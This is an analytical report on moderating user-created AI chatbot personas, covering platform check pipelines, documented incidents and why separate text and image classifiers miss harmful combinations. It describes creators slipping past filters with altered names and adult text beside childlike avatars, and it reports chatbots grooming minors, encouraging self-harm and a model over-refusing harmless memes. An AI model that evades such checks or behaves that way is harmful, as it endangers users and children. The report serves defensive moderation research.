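# Cross-modal inconsistency in the moderation of user-created AI personas

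## What a user-created persona consists of and how platforms check it

A user-created AI persona is a character that someone sets up on a chat platform for other people to talk to. The creator supplies a name, a picture, a description and instructions, and a language model plays the part. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people make on Character.AI, reports that the platform had more than 20 million active users and 18 million personas. Platforms check personas against rules on sexual content, hate, violence and impersonation, and with so many personas, software has to do much of the checking.

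Suppose a creator submits a persona called Mia with the tagline "your new girlfriend". The description says she is 23 and works in a bookshop, and her greeting is mildly flirtatious. Her avatar, the picture that represents the persona, is a drawing of a girl of about nine. A platform that permits adult romance would have no reason to refuse the text or the drawing if it checked each separately. Together, however, they present a child as a romantic partner, despite the stated age.

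Mia can get through because many platforms check a persona's text and image separately, and neither check has access to the other part. In a joint check, one model or human reviewer receives both before reaching a verdict. The questions are how often separate checks explain why abusive personas get published, and whether joint checks would catch them without blocking much harmless material.

### The parts of a persona

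Kieserman and colleagues documented Character.AI's creation page while collecting the text of 5,761,412 personas between April and August 2025. The main fields were these:

| Field | What it holds | Limit in characters | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name in chat and in public listings | 20 | Yes |
| Greeting | The first message of a new conversation | 4,096 | Yes |
| Tagline | A short line that helps users find the persona | 50 | No |
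| Description | A few sentences about the character | 500 | No |
| Definition | Instructions on how the character behaves and responds | 32,000 | No |
| Avatar ("icon") | A picture | n/a | No |

New personas are public by default, and a checkbox lets the creator keep the definition private. The other four text fields hold at most 4,666 characters in total, so a hidden definition can be almost seven times as long as all the text a visitor can read. Another option has the model vary the greeting for each new chat, so a moderator who approves the greeting has not approved the exact words users will see.

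Every text field can shape the character. To test this, Kieserman and colleagues built 40 copies of one persona, wrote the age 21 into a single field of each, and asked each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. The researchers then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields, such as 21 in one and 61 in another. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more ages conflicted, the more likely the persona was to give an age that appeared in none of the fields.

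So an adult age in the description does not establish the character's age in conversation. JanitorAI, an adults-only character platform, has a rule for a similar weakness. Under its June 2026 policy page, *Minor Related Content*, an adult age counts only if it appears in the personality or scenario field, because the system does not reliably retain what creators write in the title, tags or first message.

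Kieserman and colleagues' diagram of the creation process shows text entries going to the language model. The avatar instead mainly affects the person looking at the profile, so a tester who only questioned Mia might never come across the girl in the raincoat.

Some failures are visible in the text alone. The same researchers confirmed that Character.AI ran a keyword filter against slurs and profanity, but they still found a persona whose text described it as a "pedophile". They reported it, and it was still up several months later. A working text filter with follow-up on user reports would have been enough to remove it.

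A buyer won Character.AI at a bankruptcy auction in December 2026, and the company expects the platform to keep operating, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The new owner may change the creation page or the checks behind it.

### From submission to publication

Cantina, a social app where people chat with friends and AI characters, describes how it checks user-created characters in *Building an AI Bot*. The creator starts with the avatar and, to generate a picture, types a visual prompt such as "Young woman with freckles". A list of banned words and phrases blocks some prompts. Text classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "sexual" or "acceptable", then scan the whole prompt, and only a prompt that passes goes to the image generator. Visual classifiers check the picture for minors, sexualisation, extreme violence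 and hateful imagery. A flag can block the picture or send it to a moderator, and each new edit goes through the same process.

Uploaded photographs get stricter treatment because a creator may be using somebody's face without permission. Cantina warns the creator about image rights, asks for a promise of responsible use, and scans the photograph with visual classifiers. If the creator then alters the photograph, Cantina uses a longer list of banned words, gives the generator more instructions about what to leave out, and applies a more restrictive visual classifier.

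The personality comes afterwards. Cantina scans the instructions, adds human review and may ask for changes. By default, only people in the creator's network can find the finished persona.

This pipeline has several layers, but the text that Cantina checks with the avatar is the image prompt. The text that makes Mia a girlfriend comes in at a later stage. Cantina describes no step that compares the finished avatar with the personality, although its human reviewers may well see both. Mia might still fail at the first stage, because one of the visual classifiers detects minors. It would block her without any information about the romance. Banning one element in this way can substitute for judging the combination, but it also blocks harmless personas, such as a nine-year-old detective in a children's mystery.

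*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) described how Chai, another character app, tested each persona before publication. Creators chose keywords such as "bubbly", uploaded an image and picked a name. Chai then fed thousands of logged conversations into the new persona, sampled its replies, ran a safety classifier over them and discarded personas that looked unsafe. A different classifier handled the uploaded images.

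Unlike a word list, replaying conversations tests what the model does with the instructions, however the creator worded them. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* also judges characters by their replies in its conversation tests. But the replay leaves out the picture. Mia would answer every logged message as a 23-year-old bookseller, while the image classifier would receive a drawing of a child in a raincoat.

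Lu and colleagues offered little evidence for the framework on this point. They measured the share of words in user conversations that appeared in a dictionary of unsafe terms, and reported improvements after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. This measure tracks the language of conversations across the platform, so it cannot be used to determine how many harmful personas the replay caught or how many pictures the image classifier let through.

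More recent information on Chai and Character.AI comes from Australia's online safety commissioner, eSafety. In October 2025 it sent compulsory questions to four companies about their practices from July to September of that year, and in March 2026 it published a summary, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. According to the summary, when a classifier flagged characters as inappropriate for children, Chai removed them from its public feed and default search rather than discarding them. Character.AI reported using classifiers and keyword blocklists for text, and PhotoDNA for uploaded images. PhotoDNA compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images, so it can detect material that investigators have already catalogued but would not flag a new, innocent drawing of a child.

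Character.AI may also judge avatars separately from the persona's text. ConductAtlas' *Avatar image safety policy enforcement*, a third-party record from May 2026, preserves a message telling creators that their avatar breaks the safety policy and that they should choose another. This is weak evidence of a separate image check, since a system that also considered the text could show the same message.

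Meta's AI Studio, which opened in July 2024, let people make personas for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) describes how the tool generated a name, a tagline and four possible avatars from the creator's first description. The text and picture therefore came from the same source, though the creator could change either afterwards. A persona entered a review queue when its creator published it to close friends or to everyone. If the creator later edited it, the last published version stayed live until Meta approved the new one. The handbook does not explain whether a person or a model carried out the review, or whether the reviewer saw the avatar and the instructions together.

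Since 10 August 2026, nobody has been able to create or edit an AI Studio character, although existing ones remain active, according to an update to the launch announcement by Meta (2024). If a persona slipped through review, its creator can no longer correct it, so removal is the only remedy left.

Outside AI Studio, Meta has moved towards weighing several signals at once. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a system that checks profile details and posting patterns, as well as names, for signs of impersonation. It also gives the example of a fake site exposed by its combination of a real shop's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta credits its AI with an 80% drop in user reports of high-profile impersonation. These claims are about accounts and content in general, and Meta does not extend them to AI Studio personas.

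### How to tell whether a check works

A classifier usually returns a score, often from 0 to 1, which should be higher the more likely the content is to break a rule. The platform sets a threshold and acts on whatever scores above it. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the platform makes, so a claim that a classifier "detects" something means little without the error rates at the chosen threshold.

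In a hypothetical set of 10,000 new personas, 100 are harmful. At one threshold, a detector flags 80 of the harmful personas and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable ones.

- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 80 of 278, or about 29%.

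The detector clears 98% of acceptable personas, but about seven in ten of its flags are wrong because acceptable personas outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If the platform raises the threshold until the detector flags 50 harmful personas and 20 acceptable ones, precision rises to about 71%, but half of the harmful personas get through.

The number of personas makes this worse. If nearly all of 18 million personas were acceptable, a 2% false positive rate would produce roughly 360,000 wrong flags. Character.AI told eSafety that it had 16 moderators at the end of September 2025, eleven of them contractors. Split evenly, each moderator would have about 22,500 wrong flags to clear, in addition to reviewing the correct ones.

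Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed for this calculation. eSafety asked for the error rate of every tool. Chub AI had none, and Nomi had stopped recording the figures it once had for some tools. Chai answered only with "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI mentioned measuring precision and recall, but the published summary gives no values. The regulator also withheld some details for safety reasons and did not test the companies' claims. Its questions about filtering covered user prompts and model outputs, so even complete answers might not have shown how platforms check a persona when it is published.

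User reports are not enough to calculate recall. Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse material or activity across its whole service in those three months, but recall also depends on the number of problems that users didn't notice or didn't report.

### When text and image disagree, and when they fit too well

Mia's text and picture contradict each other, since one conveys an adult and the other a child. This is a cross-modal inconsistency, where a modality is a kind of input such as text or image. Looking for profiles whose parts disagree may not be enough to find all personas of this sort.

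A second invented persona, Doormat, has a greeting that invites users to insult him and instructions to apologise for everything. On their own, these describe a tiresome but harmless comic character. But his avatar is an ordinary portrait of a real pupil at the creator's school, so the persona becomes a way to bully that boy. A check for mismatches would pass Doormat because the picture and text don't contradict each other.

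Both personas are cases of compositional harm, which arises from combining parts that are each acceptable alone, but only Mia involves an inconsistency. Impersonation can also arise from such a combination without an inconsistency, as the harm in Doormat does. For example, ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus* describes an AI Studio persona named "Taylor Swif" whose avatar was a brunette woman with a guitar.

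Many inconsistencies are harmless, and fiction and jokes depend on them. A hamster can be captain of a pirate ship. Kieserman and colleagues' age-labelling instructions include the example of a character who is 1,000 years old and looks 20, and Cantina suggests "a flying saucer wearing a hoodie" as an avatar. Meta advised creators to make the name, tagline, avatar and welcome message work together, but the purpose was to let users know what to expect from the chat. A mismatch is generally not a violation, and a detector that treated it as one would have a very high false positive rate.

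JanitorAI is a partial exception. Its *Content Guidelines Glossary*, also from June 2026, lets moderators remove "internally contradictory" content, and a character with contradictory signs of age can fall under the ban on minors even if nothing confirms that the character is a minor. JanitorAI also removes any image that appears to show someone under 18, whatever age the text gives. Because the platform bans all underage personas, even wholesome ones, an image check can in principle enforce that part of the policy without the text, but JanitorAI (2025) asks users to report both false positives and false negatives from its automated image moderation.

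IsekaiZero, another character platform, has a different rule. Its *Content Rating Guide* allows characters who appear to be minors only in general-audience content, regardless of their stated age. The girl in the raincoat is therefore allowed in an adventure story but not as Mia. Neither an image check nor a text check can apply this rule alone, because a person or system has to compare the apparent age in the picture with the rating of the text.

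## Reported incidents and what gave each persona away

Mia and Doormat are invented, but journalists and researchers have documented many real personas that broke platform rules. Nearly all of these investigators saw only what any visitor could see, without access to classifier scores or moderators' decisions. They searched a platform, opened profiles, sometimes chatted with the persona, and asked the company for comment. Their reports still contain enough detail to work out which part of a profile would have justified refusing it, and sometimes whether the company already knew.

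### Altered names on Meta's AI Studio

In early 2025 NBC News compared user-made characters on AI Studio with Meta's rules. According to Futurism, those rules banned personas of living people, anyone who had died in the past 100 years, religious figures, and characters from copyrighted films, books and games. They also banned personas of terrorists, mass murderers and hate groups. ARPU reported that the ban on real people had an exception for those who consented.

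NBC News found about two dozen personas that broke the rules, including versions of Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Adolf Hitler, Harry Potter and Elsa from *Frozen*. Many had slightly misspelled names and pictures that only loosely resembled their subjects. This looks like a good reason to check the name and picture together, since neither quite matches the subject on its own, but a person who sees both can easily tell who is meant.

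"Taylor Swif" is a weak example of cross-modal inconsistency. The persona's greeting gave its name as Taylor Swift, correctly spelled, and promised a new album. A check for celebrity names in the greeting would have caught it without the picture, which showed a brunette with a guitar and would have added little because she didn't look much like Swift. The persona had exchanged over 2,000 messages with Instagram users before Meta removed it. Another persona was named "Jesus Christ" and called himself the Son of God in his greeting, so both text fields explicitly broke the rule on religious figures.

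It is harder to tell what gave "Jes" away. This persona had a picture of Jesus, chatted entirely in Spanish, and exchanged more than 644,000 messages, which made it far more popular than "Taylor Swif". The name alone could be short for Jessica. ARPU does not report the greeting, so a text field may have identified this persona too. If not, Meta needed either an image check that recognises religious figures or a reviewer who saw the name beside the picture. Of the personas that ARPU describes, "Jes" is the most likely to have needed a check of the name and picture together.

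Meta removed the personas that NBC News had pointed out and said it was improving its detection. Others resembling the same people and figures stayed active. In the same period, Meta announced it would relax some of its moderation and estimated that one or two in every ten of its moderation actions might be mistakes. If accurate, that estimate implies a precision of 80 to 90% across all the content Meta acted on, but Meta gave no separate figure for personas.

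### Celebrities and the parody exception

The Reuters article *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described several weeks of tests in August 2025. Reporters found dozens of flirtatious personas with the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. The personas often insisted that they were the real person and routinely made sexual advances. Some generated intimate pictures of the adults they portrayed. Meta had also let users publish personas of child celebrities. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company's tools should not have produced the intimate pictures, or any pictures of the children.

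Here the names were enough to identify the celebrities. Stone said that Meta prohibited "direct impersonation" but accepted celebrity characters that it had labelled as parodies. Many had the label, but some did not. A simple text rule can find a famous name without a parody label, and a photograph would only confirm whom the persona portrays.

The exception seems to conflict with the ban on personas of living people that Futurism described in January. Meta may have changed the rule in between, or may never have applied it strictly. The label also did little to make the personas behave like parodies. One labelled Swift persona suggested writing a love story with the tester. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the personas would qualify for the legal protection given to some imitations, because they used the stars' images without creating anything entirely new.

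A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three of the personas, including two "parody" versions of Taylor Swift. Stone called them product testing. The counts displayed on the employee's personas showed more than 10 million user interactions in total. It is hard to blame a classifier for these personas, since a Meta employee built them and made them public.

Meta took down the employee's personas soon after Reuters began trying them. Shortly before the story came out, it deleted about a dozen more, some with the parody label and some without. Stone would not comment on the removals. A parody label was supposed to make a celebrity persona acceptable, so Meta either dropped that exception for the labeled personas or had another reason to remove them, such as the sexual content of the chats.

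### Violations written in the profile

Some creators on Character.AI made little effort to hide what their personas were like. Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024) described a persona called Anderley, which had held more than 1,400 conversations and whose public profile mentioned "pedophilic and abusive tendencies" and "Nazi sympathies". When reporters posed as a 15-year-old, the persona behaved in a way that an expert on online offenders identified as grooming, which Character.AI's terms forbid.

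A spokesperson said that the company's industry-standard and custom blocklists should have caught several terms connected with the personas, and that it had changed the product as a result. So in this case a text check failed, by the company's own account. Futurism could still find profiles that advertised abusive characters after these assurances.

Kieserman and colleagues found a similar case, a "pedophile" persona that was on Character.AI despite the platform's keyword filter. They took it as a sign that Character.AI enforced the filter inconsistently. One possible explanation is that the filter checks text only when a creator enters it, so a persona made before the platform added a word to its list would stay up until someone rescanned old profiles. Outsiders cannot test this, and the filter may equally have skipped a field or failed for some more mundane reason.

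Personas of mass killers were just as easy to find. In December 2024, Futurism reported dozens of them on Character.AI, often with the killers' full names and pictures. The company deleted the ones listed in the reporters' email but did not respond to their questions. In 2026, a quick keyword search turned up many more, including 24 on a single account. CNN found a persona of the Uvalde school gunman that used his own mirror selfie as its avatar. An image check could match that selfie to a reference copy. The 24 personas on the single account all carried their subjects' names, so a list of names would have been enough to identify them.

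Text checks also need some knowledge of slang. In *Character Flaws*, a March 2025 study of five character platforms, the network analysis firm Graphika found personas on Character.AI that coached users in disordered eating, including "Disordered Ana", with over 3,000 chats, and "Ed coach", with over 5,000. Graphika also found that people in online eating disorder communities use the singer Ed Sheeran's name as code for eating disorders. If a creator gave such a persona Sheeran's name and photograph, the two would match, and a joint check might flag the persona as a celebrity impersonation or pass it as fan fiction. In either case it might miss the eating disorder content unless it also read the greeting or the definition.

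Some users searched for personas through outside catalogues because a platform might block search terms such as "eating disorder". If the platform still hosts the matching personas, it is applying its blocklist to searches when it should be applying it to the personas.

### Real people who were not famous

Platforms can easily list celebrities' names but not most other people's. Several of the worst incidents on Character.AI involved teenagers whom the public knew only because they had died.

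The BBC article *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reported on personas of Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered when she was 16. Character.AI's terms banned impersonating any person. The company said it moderated personas proactively and in response to reports, and that it had deleted these ones after being alerted to them.

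Many living women must be called Molly Russell, and one of them could reasonably give a persona her own name. A portrait of an unknown teenager also breaks no rule by itself. The name and the photograph together make it clear who the persona is meant to be, as with Doormat and the boy at his creator's school. However, a biographical detail in the description could also identify her without the photograph, and the BBC did not describe the profiles in enough detail to show whether they included one.

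Sewell Setzer III killed himself at 14 after intense conversations with a Character.AI persona, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Garcia discovered a persona of her son on the platform in March 2025, and that her lawyers found several more with a simple search. Three had his name and picture. Others had profile text that alluded to his story, and the lawyers said that one feature let users call a bot that used his voice. According to Fortune, Character.AI acknowledged to the lawyers that the personas violated its terms, and the company worked on removing them.

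By then the company had been in court over this boy for months, so it could have put his name on a blocklist without using an image model, though detecting impersonation of private people in general may well require checking text and images together.

### Personas that platforms knew about

Better detection would not help much when someone has already reported the persona. Character.AI told Futurism in 2024 that it had removed the profiles on the reporters' first list. One was still online, with a public description that plainly broke the rules on minors, and it disappeared only after the reporters asked again. The persona that Kieserman and colleagues reported also stayed online for several months after their report.

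Character.AI knew about personas of Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, as a type more than it knew about particular ones. Gazetteer SF reported in *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, 'Diddy party' simulators* that the platform had removed personas of Epstein and Harvey Weinstein after an inquiry. In October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described another Epstein persona on the platform in *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*. That persona had logged more than 3,000 conversations, according to Fortune (2025). Some creators had changed a letter of the name, as in "Jeffrey Epsten", but a human reader would still recognize it. The Bureau's reporter also found personas of Anne Frank and the missing child Madeleine McCann. A week after the story, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s.

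Character.AI still hosted Epstein personas in 2026. Barrientos, in *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios*, listed one named simply "Jeffrey Epstein", one called "Epstein Island RPG" with 7,000 interactions, and one of his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell with nearly 10,000. In fairness to the company, users can create a new copy as soon as a moderator deletes the old one, and a block on "Epstein" would also stop a persona of Brian Epstein, the Beatles' manager. A block on the full name would still allow Brian Epstein and would have caught at least the persona named "Jeffrey Epstein".

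Graphika counted 7,140 personas on Chub AI labelled directly as sexualised minors, and about 4,000 labelled with related scenarios. It found just over 100 such personas on the other four platforms combined. Fortune reported that Chub AI charged from $5 a month for its chat service and that its founder put annualised revenue at more than $1 million. Graphika found the personas through ordinary searches, which the operator could also have run. Since thousands of them had explicit labels, Chub AI most likely tolerated them, in which case a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference.

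### Where a visitor needed both text and image

Graphika's study also contains the best evidence of personas that separate checks miss. It reports that some creators got past moderation by presenting a character as an adult in the text and as a minor in the avatar and the chat. This confirms that creators on real platforms deliberately use the same mismatch as in Mia's profile. On a platform that bans every underage-looking avatar, however, an image check could be enough to catch these personas.

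A related trick was to describe a character as a child who had died and would by now be an adult. A careful reader can tell from the text alone that this character is a child.

The second example concerns Luigi Mangione, accused of shooting the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer. Graphika found close to a dozen personas of him across the five platforms. Creators often altered the spelling of his name and relied on the picture to show who the persona was. Graphika judged that the altered spellings were almost certainly meant to avoid word filters. The name and picture together identify the persona, although the altered name alone might belong to anyone and a news photograph of a defendant is unobjectionable by itself.

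Whether a persona can be identified only from text and image together depends on how good the separate checks are. A text filter that tolerates a changed letter might recognise the name in the Mangione profiles, and a face-matching system might recognise the man, though either could be unreliable. Checking text and image together would have been a natural way to catch these profiles, but perhaps not the only one.

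Graphika gives no count for either method. Its total of more than 10,000 covers personas with direct labels, so it doesn't show that mismatched personas are rare.

### Harm that appeared only in the chat

In some prominent incidents, no field gave the persona away. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1040* summarises tests that the Wall Street Journal began in January 2025 and published on 26 April. In those tests, both Meta's official personas and user-made ones engaged in sexual role-play with accounts that identified themselves as belonging to minors. A Meta spokesman called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but the company added safeguards. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that by the following Tuesday, test accounts with a minor's birthdate could no longer open AI Studio.

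Those chats were violations because of the user's age, which is not part of the persona. A romantic character that is acceptable for adults has the same name, avatar and definition when a 14-year-old opens it. Closing the service to minors was therefore a more relevant response than any change to how Meta reviewed profiles.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) raised similar concerns about children's accounts on Character.AI, where many of the personas imitate celebrities and fictional characters. According to Futurism, the company objected that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior". The objection has some force regarding how often such chats occur, but less against the finding that the personas would respond this way to a child at all.

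A persona with a reassuring profile can also produce harmful chat. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalled finding personas whose bios advertised "suicide prevention" but which drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. A system that compared the bio with the avatar would probably have approved them. Replaying logged conversations into a new persona, as Chai did, would have been more likely to catch them.

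Reports from the autumn of 2026 also concern conversations. In October, Kentucky's attorney general filed an unredacted version of a lawsuit against Character.AI. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the examples in the lawsuit, which date from 2025. In one, a chatbot advised a user who felt bad about their appearance to stop eating. The circumstances of these chats are unclear. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not, but the company had added safety measures since 2025, so the failed attempt is only weak evidence against the allegations.

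*'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, November 2026) reports that the adult performer Vanniall tested Muse, Meta's AI assistant, by posing as a fan and asking it to play her in a sexual scenario. Muse refused to portray the real woman as someone who never says no, then agreed to play a "fictional" version that was indistinguishable from her. Nobody had published a persona, so Meta had no profile to review. Meta closed AI Studio to new characters in August, but users may still be able to get a chatbot of a real person by asking for one in an ordinary chat.

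### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by which fields would have been enough reason to refuse the persona. Knowing about a persona and leaving it up is a separate failure that can accompany any of the others, so it has its own column.

| Case | Reported by | Where the violation was visible | Did the platform know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taylor Swif" and "Jesus Christ" | ARPU | Text alone | No evidence that it did |
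| "Jes" | ARPU | Image alone, or text and image together | No evidence that it did |
| Celebrity personas on Meta's apps | Reuters | Text alone: a famous name, in some cases without a parody label | Yes, for those an employee made |
| "Anderley" | Futurism | Text alone | No evidence that it did |
| Persona described as a "pedophile" | Kieserman and colleagues | Text alone | Yes, and left it up for months |
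| Mass killers under their own names | Futurism | Text alone | Knew of the type |
| Epstein and Maxwell | Barrientos | Text alone | Knew of the type |
| Labelled personas on Chub AI | Graphika | Text alone | Very probably |
| Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey | BBC | Possibly text and image together | Not before the alert, by its account |
| Sewell Setzer III | Fortune | Text alone, for a company that knew his name | Knew the name from the lawsuit |
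| Adult in the text, minor in the avatar | Graphika | Text and image together, unless the avatar is banned outright | Unknown |
| Mangione under altered names | Graphika | Text and image together, or a stronger single check | Unknown |

A blocklist that covered every field, a second scan of old profiles and quick action on reports would have dealt with most of these personas without any need to check text and images together. These measures are also cheaper than a model that reads images.

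The sample is skewed toward profiles with incriminating text, though, because reporters find personas through text searches. Graphika used search terms for each type of harm, Futurism used keywords, and Garcia's lawyers ran a simple search of the app. Mia would appear only in a search for girlfriends, and someone would have to look closely at her avatar to notice her among the many adult characters. The same bias may explain why the image alone didn't clearly give away any persona, although image classifiers may also be removing such personas before anyone sees them.

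The public rarely learns which check failed. Character.AI's admission about its blocklists is the exception. In the case of "Taylor Swif", Meta's reviewers may never have seen the greeting, or they may have read it and considered the persona harmless fun. The first mistake calls for a software change and the second for clearer instructions to reviewers. Meta promised to improve its "detection measures", which could mean either.

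## Why two separate scores cannot reveal a harmful combination

Graphika found creators who got past moderation by describing a persona as an adult in the text while showing a minor in the avatar. The way platforms usually combine their checks can explain why this works. Image classifiers check the picture itself for nudity, violence or extremist imagery. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that they cannot catch an AI-generated protest scene that is harmful only because a false caption places it in a different city.

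### Two scores and two thresholds

Write T(t) for the score that a text classifier gives to a persona's text t, and V(v) for the score that an image classifier gives to its avatar v. With a threshold a for text and b for images, the common rule is:

> Publish the persona if T(t) < a and V(v) < b.

Suppose Mia's platform permits adult romance but, like IsekaiZero's *Content Creator Guide*, bars childlike characters from it. Both thresholds are 0.50. Mia's text scores 0.30 because flirtation slightly resembles the sexual content the platform bans. The drawing of the girl in a raincoat scores 0.04. The table compares Mia with three other personas made from similar parts, with invented scores in brackets.

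| | Girl in a raincoat (0.04) | Woman in a summer dress (0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult romance (0.30) | Mia: forbidden | Acceptable |
| Children's mystery (0.02) | Acceptable | Acceptable |

All four personas pass, although the policy forbids Mia. Her scores don't stand out from the others. The woman's image scores higher than the girl's, as it might with a classifier trained to detect nudity, because a summer dress shows more skin than a raincoat.

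### What a harm score leaves out

Both classifiers may have worked correctly. To recognise the problem, a reviewer needs to know both that the persona is a romantic partner and that she looks about nine, but each check has reduced its input to a score that measures neither.

No later step can recover those facts. A drawing of a teapot could also score 0.04, and a romance persona with that drawing as its avatar would then have the same two scores as Mia. Any system that receives only the scores must treat the two personas alike, whether it adds the scores, multiplies them or feeds them into a large neural network.

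*Moderation*, OpenAI's documentation for its free moderation service, gives a real example of such outputs. The service returns flags and scores for 13 categories of harm, but no estimate of a character's age or identity. Seven of the categories, including harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only for text. An image sent on its own scores 0 in all seven, so the girl and the teapot would get the same scores in those categories. Sending Mia's text in the same request probably wouldn't help, because those categories do not support images. It is unclear which character platforms, if any, use the service.

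An image and a text can each score very low even when their combination is harmful. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,122 harmful image-text pairs. OpenAI's service gave average scores of 0.0029 to the images and 0.000118 to the texts. The pairs were designed to be extreme cases. One AI agent replaced obvious signs of harm, such as knives and drugs, with innocent-looking objects, other agents judged whether the harm was still discoverable, and human annotators confirmed the final pairs. Most creators are unlikely to disguise harm this carefully.

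### Lowering the thresholds

To block Mia, a platform would have to lower the text threshold to 0.30 or the image threshold to 0.04. Lowering the text threshold would also block the romance with the adult avatar. Lowering the image threshold would also block the girl in the children's mystery and both personas that use the picture of the woman. Two separate thresholds offer no other way to block Mia, because they can only reject a text with every avatar or an avatar with every text.

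The number of personas wrongly blocked depends on how many acceptable ones share the flagged part. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 new personas are romances whose text scores at least 0.30, and 20 of these have childlike avatars. Lowering the text threshold to 0.30 catches all 20 but wrongly blocks the other 2,980, so its precision is under 1%.

Some platforms accept a similar loss in their policies. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* prohibits any bot that appears to be a minor, and so does JanitorAI.

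There is some evidence that strict checks on individual parts block harmless material. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether each of about 500 memes was hateful. The model refused to answer 144 times. When the researchers sent only the pictures from those 144 memes, it refused 72 of them. The refused pictures included one of Adolf Hitler, but also a popular meme picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing.

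Selvanayagam and Kurti attributed the other 72 refusals to a text filter, by elimination. But they never sent the text alone, so the combination of text and picture could have triggered those refusals. Their table of right and wrong answers also adds up to 487 memes, when it should cover only the 343 that the model didn't refuse. The repeated refusals of harmless pictures are therefore better evidence than the paper's error rates.

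### Adding the scores

Instead of using two thresholds, a platform could add the scores and compare the total with a single threshold c:

> Publish the persona if T(t) + V(v) < c.

With the scores in the table, this doesn't help. Mia's total is 0.34, while the acceptable romance with the adult avatar has 0.45.

Now suppose the text classifier measures how romantic the persona is, and the image classifier measures how childlike the avatar looks. Mia scores about 1 on both, for a total of about 2. The romance with the adult avatar and the mystery with the girl each total about 1, and the mystery with the woman totals about 0. With a threshold of 1.5, the platform blocks Mia and publishes the other three. When only one of the four combinations is harmful, adding the scores can be enough to identify it, as long as they measure the right facts.

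Adding the two scores fails when the harm depends on whether the text and picture match. Suppose the creator of Doormat, the persona who apologises for everything, replaces the portrait with a cartoon and gives the persona a first name. Two pupils at the school are Tom, who has red curls, and Ben, who wears an eyepatch. A Doormat with the name and distinctive feature of either boy is a way to bully him. A Doormat named Tom with an eyepatch, or Ben with red curls, resembles nobody at the school and is harmless.

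The classifiers may give the two names and the two cartoons any scores at all. The totals for the two harmful personas add up to:

> [T(Tom) + V(curls)] + [T(Ben) + V(eyepatch)]

The totals for the two acceptable personas add up to:

> [T(Tom) + V(eyepatch)] + [T(Ben) + V(curls)]

The two harmful personas' totals add up to the same number as the two acceptable personas' totals, because both sums contain the same four scores. A threshold c would separate the personas only if each harmful one had a total of at least c and each acceptable one had a total below c. The harmful totals would then add up to at least 2c and the acceptable totals to less than 2c. This is impossible because the sums are equal, so no threshold can separate the personas.

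Giving one classifier more weight doesn't change the result, because a weighted score is just another score. Multiplying the scores fails too, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the same proof applies.

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) counted the rules that an additive score cannot reproduce in the simplest case, with one yes-or-no fact from the text and one from the image. There are 16 possible rules for which of the four combinations to flag, and an additive score can reproduce 14 of them. The exceptions are "flag if the facts match" (XNOR) and "flag if they differ" (XOR). For three facts on each side, Hessel and Lee generated more than 5 million random rules, and an additive score could not reproduce any of them perfectly.

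*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) treats XOR as a classic case where two inputs together carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. In the Doormat example, if all four personas are equally common, half of the Toms are harmful. Neither a text classifier trained on the personas' names nor an image classifier trained on the cartoons would learn anything useful.

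Hessel and Lee also tested this on artificial data. Each example contained two lists of random numbers, one standing in for a text and the other for an image, and the label depended on multiplying them together. An additive model got 52.8% right, hardly better than guessing, while two models that could represent interactions got 99.6% and 99.0%.

Real posts may seldom require such interactions. Hessel and Lee studied seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the intent behind an Instagram post. When they replaced the best model's predictions on each task with the closest additive approximation, performance barely changed on six of the seven. They leave open whether the tasks were easy to solve additively or the models of 2020 were too weak to use the interactions.

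The incident reports fit the first explanation, since the text alone was enough to identify most of those personas. An additive system might therefore do well on a typical sample of personas and still be unable to distinguish harmful Doormats from harmless ones.

### Late fusion, early fusion and Hateful Memes

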